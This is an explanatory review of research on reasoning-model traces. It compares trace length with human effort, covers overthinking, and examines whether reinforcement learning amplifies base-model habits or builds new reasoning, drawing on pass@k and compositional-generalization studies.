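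The gap was wider for 48 sentences such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did", which seem fine until the reader tries to work out the comparison. R1's traces for these were, on average, over 1,000 tokens longer than for ordinary sentences. But R1 also commonly wrote about 1,000 tokens on the ordinary version ("than boys did"), and sometimes around 3,000. It debated grammar that fluent speakers handle without comment, and repeated whole phrases. R1 wrote more on the items that people find hard, but it also reasoned at far greater length than a person would on the easy ones.

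The broader claim comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda et al., 2025). The paper prompted several published responses, including one on whether traces reflect a "cognitive cost" or a "performative scaffolding". De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace need not be faithful for its length to account for the effort of human thinking. This is reasonable, because a trace could misdescribe how a model reached its answer and still get longer whenever the problem required more work.

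Later studies found a similar relationship in other tasks. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared six models with people on content-moderation dilemmas involving pairs of slurs, using 27,810 human decisions. Across 28 combinations of slurs, the median human response time correlated with the median number of reasoning tokens at 0.83 to 0.93, depending on the model. Medians smooth out variation between people and between traces, so these correlations don't show that a model's trace length predicts how long a particular person will take.

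Question length is one possible confounder, since people need more time to read longer questions and models may write more about them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) examined this in tasks that require finding the best explanation for some facts. Question length correlated with human response time at 0.67. After the researchers controlled for question length, the relationship between human time and trace length remained highly significant for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

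*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found no change in how closely trace length matched human time when two gpt-oss models had a larger reasoning budget. A change might be expected if trace length reflected effort the way human time does. The researchers interpret the budget as an upper limit, and caution that token count is a coarse measure of computation because a model may do more work on some tokens than on others.

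These correlations are good evidence that many problems demand more of both people and models, but much weaker evidence that the two use the same method. A pocket calculator and a person both need more steps to multiply longer numbers, and that doesn't show that they multiply in the same way.

### Too much reasoning, and switching too soon

On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, R1 wrote an average of 1,388 tokens when Marjanović and colleagues set no limit. They then cut its traces off at various lengths and made it answer from what it had written. They could remove nearly half the tokens without losing much accuracy.

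*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) tested a different intervention, making words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" less likely as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output wrote. Responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, and accuracy fell at most slightly at each of the five difficulty levels tested.

Models differ in how they use the extra text. When Li, Fan and colleagues classified the text of answers to 50 GSM8K problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B used 56 percent of its tokens for verification, compared with 11 percent on the olympiad problems. R1 used only 8 percent for verification and far more for reading the question. These figures include both the trace and the final answer.

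On harder problems, more reasoning helps up to a point. Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 R1 traces for each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and sorted each problem's traces by length. Averaged over the problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell. Multiplication of numbers with 7 to 11 digits followed the same pattern. Regardless of trace length, R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed above twelve.

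The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors. An attempt that goes wrong early may run long because the model keeps searching for a solution. The researchers found examples of this, but also traces in which R1 reached the right answer, wrongly rejected it while checking, and ended with a different one. Stopping earlier would have preserved the right answer only in the second kind of trace.

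A model can also fail by giving up on a promising approach too early, which some researchers call underthinking. The short, abandoned rounds in R1's traces fit this description, and so do some of Li, Fan and colleagues' results. In 500 traces from five models, spending a larger share of the trace on exploring predicted a wrong answer, as did going straight from exploring to a final answer. Following exploration with further analysis or a comment on progress predicted a correct answer. But the abandoned ideas may have been bad ones, and a model may explore more because it is already struggling with the problem. A better test would be to return the model to an approach it dropped, make it continue, and measure how often it succeeds.

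Some newer models still reason too much. Marjanović and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on two models released in mid-2025. The larger Qwen3 model went through the same stages as R1, with even longer traces, while gpt-oss-120b wrote much shorter traces without the repeated reconsideration. In both models, accuracy rose with trace length up to a point and then fell. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) trained models to stop sooner and found that their shorter traces kept nearly the same proportions of exploring, calculating and checking. Because the traces could still be shortened, this result suggests that excess reasoning had not disappeared by 2026, at least in the models used. It is less clear whether newer models still switch approaches too early, because counting stages or tokens doesn't show whether a switch was premature.

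The table below rates the evidence for each comparison with people. Many of the findings about models are well supported even where there is little evidence about people.

| Feature | Comparison | Human evidence | Strength of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and difficulty | Traces tend to be longer where people are slower or less accurate | Response times or accuracy in several tasks | Strong for the correlation, weak for a shared method |
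| Kinds of reasoning step | Models show every element that people do | 1,346 transcripts on 30 problems | Moderate, since a model did the coding |
| Density of steps | Models spell out more steps | The same transcripts | Moderate, since speech leaves steps out |
| Checking on open-ended problems | Falls sharply in models, slightly in people | The same transcripts, ten problems of each kind | Moderate |
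| Checking and backtracking before a wrong answer | Less common in models | The same transcripts | Tentative, with about 90 incorrect model traces |
| Coherence of failed reasoning | Holds up better in models | The same transcripts | Moderate |
| Order of episodes in mathematics | Broadly fits Schoenfeld's scheme | No new human transcripts | Weak |
| Quick first guesses | Rare in R1, common in accounts of human reasoning | General theory, no matched transcripts | Weak |
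| Returning to settled points on easy problems | Frequent in R1 and Qwen3, apparently unusual in people | A handful of transcripts and everyday experience | Weak on how often people do it |
| Accuracy falling in very long attempts | Found in R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss | No matched human measurements | Unknown |

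## The view that training brings out reasoning already present in human text

Models' traces contain every kind of reasoning step that researchers have identified in transcripts of people thinking aloud. Many researchers think the models learned these steps from people. Pretraining text includes forum posts whose writers correct themselves, worked problems that end with a check, and occasional passages in which the author gives up on an approach and starts again. A base model learns to continue such passages, so it can produce similar ones before reinforcement learning, though it seldom does. Reinforcement learning then makes checking and restarting common if they appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

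A stronger version of this view is that the base model, given enough attempts, could solve every problem the trained model can. This claim about ability is separate from the claim about style, because a model could take all its phrases from human text and still combine them into solutions that its base model would almost never write.

### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

The claim about style has direct support. Liu and colleagues found "wait" and "Aha" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base. They gave 500 problems from MATH to base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, and nearly all the models sometimes reflected on their own work. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula. Stage directions like this are common in internet comments and rare in mathematics,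 so the line very probably comes from human writing.

The Qwen models are weaker evidence for this view. They answered questions best without a prompt template, which led Liu and colleagues to suspect that Alibaba had pretrained them on questions joined to answers. Some of those answers may have come from chat models rather than people. This matters because most experiments on this subject start from a Qwen model.

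Base models also reflect, though rarely. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous reflection in about 0.6 percent of a pretrained model's answers to MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the base version of Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" an average of about 0.3 times per response, compared with 5.7 times after reinforcement learning.

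In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025) examined when a model becomes able to correct itself. They studied OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. They gave 40 of these copies worked solutions containing deliberate errors, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. Across six sets of problems, the model recovered from an error at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of model copy and problem set. An early copy wrote, "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." Accuracy rose with further pretraining, and its correlation with the logarithm of the computing used averaged 0.76.

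Requiring at least one recovery is an easy standard to meet. The models corrected their own mistakes less often, with a success in 154 of the 240 combinations. That test was harder by design because it included only questions that every copy of the same size had answered wrongly.

Adding "Wait," helped mainly when the model went on to point out an error. It then recovered about as often as when the researchers had written "Wait, I made a mistake". Otherwise it did about as well as with no added word. Pretraining had evidently taught OLMo-2 that a correction often follows "wait". But Shah and colleagues supplied the word, whereas a model working alone has to produce it in the right places.

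### Why one model improved and another did not

If reinforcement learning amplifies existing habits, a base model that already has useful habits should gain more from it than one that lacks them. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this with two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both in the same way on Countdown, the number game used in *Stream of Search*. In one puzzle, the goal is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models' scores were similarly low at the start. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

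The researchers looked for four behaviors in the models' output: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Backward chaining means working back from the target, for example by looking for factors of 75 when the target is 75.

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama did, and more often even than Llama-3.1-70B, a model over 20 times Qwen's size. During training, Qwen's scores rose as it verified and backtracked more.

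To test whether the behaviors caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write Countdown traces that displayed chosen behaviors, and fine-tuned Llama on them before reinforcement learning. When the traces included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen after reinforcement learning. Empty traces did not help, and neither did traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens, so extra length alone was not enough.

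Llama did just as well when every example trace ended in a wrong answer. Apparently the examples only had to supply the behaviors, because the reward could then separate the uses that worked from those that didn't. When the examples contained all four behaviors, training made backtracking and verification more common and the other two less common.

The researchers also looked for these behaviors in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and similar material, and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent. They then selected documents that contained the behaviors and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pretraining on only 8.3 million tokens of this material, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. The same amount of rewritten text without the behaviors had little effect.

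These experiments strongly support the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies habits a model already has, at least in small models playing one game. They give less support to the idea that human text is a sufficient source of those habits. Llama was trained on an enormous amount of human writing and still had too little of the habits to be useful, and in both remedies a language model wrote or rewrote the text.

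Training did not always preserve the human-sounding style, either. Early in training, Qwen wrote comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it often tried combinations without comment until one worked.

### Counting success over many attempts

Testing the claim about ability requires giving the base model more than one chance. Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

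1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model can solve 90 percent of the problems on a test, but succeeds on each in only 5 percent of attempts. After training, it can solve only 70 percent of the problems, but succeeds on each of those in 80 percent of attempts.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 56% |
| 10 | 36% | 70% |
| 30 | 71% | 70% |
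| 100 | 89% | 70% |

The trained model looks about 12 times better with one attempt, but the base model is ahead from the thirtieth attempt on. In this example, training made the model far more reliable, but the model lost the ability to solve a fifth of the problems.

In practice, researchers don't know p. They sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n would include a correct one:

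pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same kind of crossover in real models. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They compared each base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models led when few attempts were allowed, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming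 and for problems with images, although the starting models in those tests had already learned to follow instructions.

The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

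As training continued, the model's score rose with one attempt per problem but fell with 256. On competition problems held out from training, the base model scored 10.2 percent with one attempt and 69.1 percent with 256. After 150 steps the scores were 25.1 and 68.3 percent, and after 450 steps they were 28.3 and 63.9 percent.

The crossover doesn't always occur. On MATH500, the base model solved 96.2 percent of the problems with 256 attempts, while models trained with six different algorithms solved between 96.4 and 97.4 percent. One of them fell below the base model, to 95.4 percent, but only after longer training. A test leaves little room for a difference when models can eventually solve nearly all of it.

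Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. So Yue and colleagues read traces from the problems the models solved least often. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one trace with valid reasoning. Five of six AIME problems did, excluding one unclear case.

In one of the AIME traces they print as correct, the base model makes two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model gets a negative number, writes that "there is an error in our calculations", starts again twice, and reaches the right answer, 73. Its last attempt uses 1,924 instead of 2,024 as the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900, and 805 instead of 905 as the sum of 437 and 468. The trace is good evidence about style, because the model noticed an impossible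 result and restarted as a person might, but it is weaker evidence about ability.

Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's traces were under the base model. These traces closely resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. This suggests that training had not produced a way of writing unfamiliar to the base model, but the test covered only two problems, with 16 traces from each model.

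By contrast, a model trained to imitate R1's traces scored higher than its base model however many attempts both were given, which suggests that the traces taught it something new.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models in October 2026, using 120 AIME problems. With one attempt, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's score from 10.3 to 19.8 percent. With 256 attempts, the base model scored 61.6 percent and the trained model 61.4 percent. For Qwen3-8B, the base model scored 68.3 percent with 256 attempts and the trained model 66.8 percent. The trained models again lost their advantage with more attempts, but the base models' lead was very small. Critics dispute whether one success in hundreds of attempts shows a real ability, and some report new skills after longer or different training.

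### Better sampling instead of training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model's better traces more frequent, sampling differently from the base model might have the same effect without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this by sharpening, which means favoring traces to which the base model already assigns high probability. They weighted each complete trace by its probability raised to a power, usually 4.

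Sharpening the probabilities of whole traces differs from lowering the temperature, which makes the choice of each next token less random. Suppose one opening step leads to a single trace with a probability of 40 percent, and another leads to three traces with probabilities of 20 percent each. Squaring the probabilities of whole traces gives the first step a weight of 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.04, or 0.12, so the first is more likely. Lowering the temperature to the same degree squares the total probability of each step, 0.4 and 0.6, giving 0.16 and 0.36, so the second is more likely. Sharpening whole traces therefore favors a step that leads to one very probable trace, even if another step leads to several less probable traces with a higher total probability.

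An exact calculation would have to cover every possible trace, so Karan and Du approximated it. The model writes a draft, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen point. A program compares the probabilities of the two versions and selects one to keep, with some randomness. This cycle of rewriting and comparing runs ten times for every block of 192 tokens. The method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

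With this method, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.6 to 74.8 percent on MATH500, close to the 78.5 percent of a version trained with GRPO on mathematics. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 57.3 percent, above the trained version's 53.7 percent. Much of the gain on MATH500 came from the simplest kind of sharpening, since lowering the temperature alone raised the score to 69.0 percent.

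Karan and Du's method also made traces longer, raising the average from 600 tokens with ordinary sampling to 679. The average after GRPO was 671. Some lengthening can therefore come from selecting more probable traces. But these traces are much shorter than R1's, so the experiment can't explain most of R1's length.

Later results are mixed. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler with the same aim that was 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 tests. But Zhang and colleagues found that Karan and Du's method recovered only 18 to 27 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500, across three base models. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B scored 9.6 percent with the method, 10.0 percent with ordinary sampling and 23.1 percent after reinforcement learning.

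Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline, because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a lowered temperature. But on AIME, the method also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 percent and about doubled the number that ended in repetition. This may be because language models can assign high probability to repetitive text. Sharpening seems to account for a substantial part of the gain on moderately hard problems but, so far, little of the gain on hard ones, though a better sampler might change that.

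### Learning when to use familiar steps

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. The network sorted them by the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. For each kind of step, the researchers then found an adjustment to a base model's activations that made the base model more likely to write that kind of step.

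They combined the two models into a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, its activations determined which adjustment to apply. For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids recovered about 76 percent of the difference in accuracy between the base and trained models. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 69.5 to 95.5 percent, compared with 97.2 percent for its trained version. The researchers adjusted only about 5 to 12 percent of the tokens, and random adjustments made the base models worse.

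For five models that had learned from example traces, the hybrids recovered only about 11 percent of the difference. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. They acknowledged that the low figure might instead be due to a weakness in their method.

The hybrids did not show that base models can reason this well alone, because the trained model took part throughout and the researchers had fitted the adjustments to its choices. On MATH500, the two larger hybrids also recovered only 50 and 60 percent of the difference. Deciding when to check a result is a large part of reasoning well, so a model that learns to do this has gained a skill, even if every step is familiar.

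Zhang and colleagues separated style from ability more directly. They generated text with the base version of Qwen3-4B, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, about 4 percent of the time. Accuracy on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3 percent. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly report that sharpening changes a base model's behavior mainly at a small number of uncertain points.

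The trained model usually began with "Alright". Making the base model begin the same way produced about a third of the full gain, raising its accuracy to 13.2 percent. The word may make the base model more likely to continue as if someone were working through a problem.

Adding "Wait" had the opposite effect. When a simple rule inserted it after certain section headings, accuracy fell to 4.5 percent. Under another rule, which inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model used the word about as often without a similar drop in accuracy.

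Zhang and colleagues also looked at problems that the base model failed in all 16 attempts but the combined models solved. In the successful responses, opening and pause words made up about 2 percent of the substitutions, while three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. To measure what well-placed reflection contributes, they suggest keeping only the reflective substitutions, where the trained model makes them, and comparing the result with a rule that inserts the same words equally often.

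## The view that training builds reasoning the base model lacked

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human-written worked solutions because it expected imitating them to limit the model's performance and keep it from finding what *DeepSeek-R1* calls "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". Outcome-based reinforcement learning allows such pathways in principle because it rewards any text that leads to a correct answer, whether or not a person would have written it.

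This argument shows only that training could go beyond human methods. The model still learns from its own attempts, and the early ones come from a base model trained largely on human writing. To get much further, it has to build on its success with easier problems to solve harder ones.

Suppose a problem takes six steps, and the base model gets each step right 10 percent of the time. It will complete all six about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts will almost certainly fail. But it will solve a two-step problem about once in 100 attempts, which is often enough to earn some rewards. If training on two-step problems raises the success rate of each step to 90 percent, the model will solve the six-step problem in about 53 percent of attempts. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but it would almost never have produced the whole solution. Most of the evidence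 for this view concerns gains of this kind.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

The strongest evidence against this view is Yue and colleagues' finding that base models catch up with trained ones when both get enough attempts. But pass@k checks only final answers, which a model can sometimes guess. A random guess at an AIME answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so 1,024 guesses have about a 64 percent chance of including the right answer. Qu therefore recommends in *Primitives and Paths* (2026) checking the reasoning in a sample of successful traces, as Yue and colleagues did on a small scale.

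A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, as in the AIME trace with two arithmetic mistakes that canceled out. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and the reasoning is accurate and complete. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c is the number of attempts that meet both conditions. If 4 of 10 attempts have the right answer but only one of those has valid reasoning, pass@3 is 83 percent and CoT-Pass@3 is 30 percent.

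Wen and colleagues used five mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, to compare Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged each trace several times, and the researchers manually checked some of its judgments on the hardest problems.

On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks, where the base model soon found valid solutions. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems, whereas its training had used only mathematics problems with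 whole-number answers.

These results suggest that some of the base model's apparent ability on AIME came from right answers with invalid reasoning. However, they depend on the judge, which had learned from R1's output. It may accept long, explicit traces like R1's more readily and mark terse but sound ones as incomplete, which would favor the trained model. Rewriting both models' traces in the same style before judging them would help test this. The comparison also covers only one trained model and one subject.

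Wen and colleagues also explain mathematically how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with valid reasoning. Let α be the chance that valid reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that invalid reasoning does. In a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantages are

valid reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

invalid reasoning: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, valid reasoning gets about +0.97 on average and invalid reasoning about −0.24. Training therefore favors valid reasoning without inspecting it, as long as α is greater than β.

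In the researchers' own training run, scores on the stricter measure improved on AIME 2024 within the first 20 steps. But the explanation works only if the model already reasons validly some of the time, because otherwise training has no valid reasoning to reinforce. It is therefore compatible with the view that training amplifies existing habits. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but many of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

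### Longer and more varied training

The trained models in these comparisons may just have needed longer or more varied training. In 2025, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues introduced ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and ended before the models could explore properly.

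*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes the ProRL recipe as more training steps, a wide variety of tasks, and periodic resets of the reference model used in the KL penalty, as in DeepSeek's training.

In their controlled study of training stages, Zhang and colleagues note that ProRL improved performance on synthetic reasoning tasks that base models handle poorly. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers also detected new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some losses on pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron reported gains over its starting model at up to 1,024 attempts, including a lasting lead on recent programming problems. These results suggest that the crossover Yue and colleagues found is not inevitable.

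Shorter training runs can still show the older pattern. *What Broke & Why* describes one in which the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed. The developers then canceled a planned longer run, which saved money but left the effect of longer training untested. They acknowledged that ProRL's different recipe might expand what a model can solve.

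### Learning to combine known functions

Researchers can rarely tell what the base model already knew about ordinary mathematics problems. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore taught a model 25 string functions with meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes adjacent repeated letters, and another appends a string's mirror image. Applying them in that order turns "tihess" into "tihes" and then "tihessehit".

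The researchers first had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, work out examples with each function's code in view. They then removed the code and fine-tuned the model on its correct examples, so that it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, they trained copies of this model in different ways. The reinforcement learning rewarded only the correct final string. The test problems combined functions the model had learned in the first stage but not practiced in the second.

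| Second-stage training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Training on pairs also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1 to 15 percent. Fine-tuning on the same kind of problem brought little improvement. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely, whereas this kind of fine-tuning discards them.

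On the harder five-function problems, a model trained on a mixture of single functions and pairs led its starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, its lead shrank with more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' results. Yuan and colleagues argue that a benchmark made up largely of problems the base model can already solve may therefore hide new skills.

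The skill also carried over to Countdown. A model that had learned Countdown's basic operations solved about 17 percent of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on string problems that included pairs, but not on Countdown, it solved 35 percent. A model with the same string training but no preparation in Countdown failed completely.

The model trained on pairs also made different mistakes. On three-function problems, the other models ignored the combination in more than half of their responses, often by analyzing only one function. The model trained on pairs never ignored the combination, and most of its errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

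This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can enable a model to use unfamiliar combinations of functions. It is weaker evidence that the model learned to combine functions from scratch, because Llama's pretraining surely included code with nested functions. Fine-tuning on single functions may also have trained the model to apply only one function at a time, and reinforcement learning may have reversed this. Testing the original Llama model on the nested problems, with the function definitions provided, would show how well it could combine functions before any of this training.

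### When each view is right

In a controlled study, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic puzzles with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on puzzles of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which largely ruled out lucky guesses.

On puzzles within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning improved the score with one attempt but not the score with 128 attempts (pass@128). The base model could already solve nearly all of them given enough attempts. Training on puzzles with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, improved pass@128 by as much as 42 percent on puzzles beyond the pretraining range, including some with 15 to 20 operations. Training on puzzles that were far too hard removed the benefit.

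Reinforcement learning therefore expanded the range of problems the models could solve when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but not impossible for them. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing problems that a model usually fails on the first attempt but sometimes solves when given many attempts.

A second experiment varied the setting of the puzzles, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining included long puzzles in a common setting but only two-operation puzzles in a rare one. When the rare setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not help the models reason in it. When it made up 1 percent, the models learned to solve puzzles of up to 20 operations in that setting. Their solutions to short puzzles mostly repeated structures from the common setting, while their solutions to longer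 puzzles included more new structures.

This helps reconcile the two views, because Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while Yuan and colleagues invented their task. But the puzzles involve only arithmetic, so the study can't show whether reinforcement learning would discover a new kind of step.

### Why similar experiments disagree

Other researchers have had less success in teaching models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned separate mathematical skills well through reinforcement learning but usually failed on problems that required combining them. Their accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills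 may not be enough for combined tasks. Both results support the claim by Yuan and colleagues that training must include combined tasks, but in some experiments including them was not enough.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic problems written in unfamiliar symbols. When the fine-tuning examples included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without such examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, also found that fine-tuning established the ability to combine steps, but in their study reinforcement learning maintained that ability without extending it to longer combinations.

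Qu's experiments offer a likely explanation for the disagreement. They used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 8 becomes 1. Fine-tuning taught small models each operation separately, and some models also saw examples that combined the two. All the models then received the same reinforcement learning on combined problems. The table gives their scores on new ones.

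| Model and fine-tuning | Before: 1 attempt | Before: 64 attempts | After: 1 attempt | After: 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, separate operations only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, separate operations only | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

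Every model in the table could perform each operation almost perfectly, but Qwen learned to combine them only after seeing examples that combined them. Gemma appeared to be an exception, but Qu found that before reinforcement learning it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for training to build on.

The same explanation may account for the conflict between Yuan and colleagues' results and those of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved about 5 percent of three-function problems, so it could earn rewards on easier two-function problems. If Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models almost never solved a combined problem, they would have had almost no rewards to learn from. Matching the initial success rates in the two experiments would test this.

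### Gains and losses in the same model

A model can also learn to solve new problems while losing the ability to solve others, which a single pass@k score does not show. In tests reported in *Flat-RLVR* (2026), training with GRPO lost 6.3 percent of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4 percent that it could not. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also found that some problems the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable during training. It attributes the decline in the overall score to overtraining.

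Some of those changes could be due to chance. If a model solves a problem in 0.3 percent of attempts, it has about a 54 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Two tests of the same model would give different results on such a problem about half the time. Testing the base model twice would show how many apparent gains and losses come from sampling alone. A second experiment in the overtraining study provides somewhat stronger evidence. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

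Earlier fine-tuning may also affect the outcome. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to partly pretrained models improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When the models were first fine-tuned on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly improved pass@1. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the models how to solve the questions, leaving less to discover. But 32 attempts are few, and the base models might have caught up if given several hundred.

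Researchers can also interpret similar results in opposite ways. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training on GSM8K. Its score rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent with one attempt per problem and from 94.5 to 96.9 percent with 256. They took the 94.5 percent starting score as evidence that the model already had the knowledge. That is reasonable for most of the problems, but the rise at 256 attempts also suggests that the model could solve slightly more problems after training.

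The most direct evidence that training builds new procedures is in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements, then rewarded only correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at single replacements, then learned valid shortcuts that combined several replacements into one, and reused them. After this training, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

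Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B on the task of simplifying logical circuits. After training, the model could find compressed solutions in 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. These shortcuts also worked on a type of problem that had never required them during training. The starting model could already perform the smaller steps, so training had combined them into new procedures.

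AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so their reasoning can lead to results that no person had reached. But a proof doesn't settle whether training built reasoning the base model lacked, because it doesn't show how often the base model would have found the same steps, or how much reinforcement learning contributed compared with tools and extensive search.

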